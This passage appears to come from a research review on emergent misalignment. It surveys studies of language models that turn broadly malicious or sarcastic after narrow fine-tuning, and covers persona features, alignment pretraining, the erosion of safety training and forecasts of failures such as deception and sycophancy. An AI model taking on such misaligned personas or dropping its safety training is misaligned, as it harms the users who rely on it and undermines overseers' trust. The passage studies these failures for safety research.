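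The format of the training data also affects emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions that return the same advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that questions and answers a model had generated from human-written documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, but the documents themselves did not.

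Training on human writing can cause emergent misalignment in some cases. Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent, so a fall in alignment scores after fine-tuning is not always due to bad content. Domingues and colleagues control for this by training a second model on good answers to the same questions, and these control models showed almost no emergent misalignment.

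These results mean that "harmful medical advice" doesn't fully describe what the model learns from. The effect still appears in controlled comparisons, so the results don't make it an artefact.

### Concepts learned from human text

The character that misaligned models take on evidently comes from human writing. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features, to see what had changed in GPT-4o. In ordinary text, the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other influential features were related to sarcasm. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four other models.

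*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why a model would learn such characters. A speaker's values and style stay the same from one document to the next, so a model that infers them can predict the speaker's text more easily. In compression terms, the model stores a villain's traits once and reuses them wherever a villain speaks. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters.

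A narrow change can spread to other tasks even in a model that was not trained on human text. Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences with no meaning. Each task had two acceptable answers, type A and type B, such as the last step of a sequence and the first. They trained the model to give type A answers in every task, then retrained it to give type B answers in a single task and subject. The model then gave type B answers in other tasks and subjects too, especially similar ones. Neither type was harmful, so the experiment shows how a narrow change can spread, but not why it would make a model malicious. The earlier training had also moved all the tasks to type A together, which may have given the model a single mechanism for switching them between the two types.

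Changing the text about AI in a model's training data affects its behaviour, but does not seem to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When about 1% of the text described AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, the share of misaligned choices in a set of test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. With the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly, the share rose to 51%. But Tice and colleagues report that their interventions did not reduce emergent misalignment. One possible reason is that a model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems has still learned about many other characters.

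Giordani proposes that narrow training wears away earlier safety training, so the model's older behaviour returns without any change of persona. As evidence, the misaligned model and the version from before safety training gave similar probabilities to a harmful sentence that the safety-trained version rated unlikely. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes a related argument and measures compression. It reports that further training makes models forget their alignment training more readily than their much larger pretraining data.

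But lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the alignment scores of misaligned models usually differed from those of the pretrained model, with average correlations across questions of about 0.3. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports the opposite effect, in which training a model that had not learned to refuse on two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal acts, improved its behaviour on many others. Lost safety training cannot explain this improvement, but a change of persona or overlap between features could.

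### Forecasts made before training

None of these studies measured how many bits a broad and a narrow change would each take and then predicted which one a model would learn. Giordani came close, since a model's loss on a word is a code length, but he compared the pattern of losses between insecure code and the harmless control, not the total code length needed to learn each candidate rule. *Language Models Resist Alignment* measured how well models compress whole datasets. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test the explanations against each other.

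Forecasts that don't use description lengths already have some success. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They tested forecasts on datasets and models they had not used to build the forecaster, including the five most capable of their 17 models. Advanced language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the best of them gave the first a higher probability 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

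Their own system reached 80%. It combines four signals: how often the failure appeared in other training runs, how often the model already showed it, how consistently the data encourage it, and how strongly they encourage misbehaviour of any kind. A language model estimates the last two by reading the dataset, and the system relies mostly on the last. That signal may partly reflect which broad rules have short descriptions for a network trained on human text, since the language model was trained on such text too. Researchers could test this by measuring the rules' description lengths on separate copies of the model being trained and adding them as a fifth signal. If the forecasts did not improve, the compression explanation would add little to a careful reading of the data.
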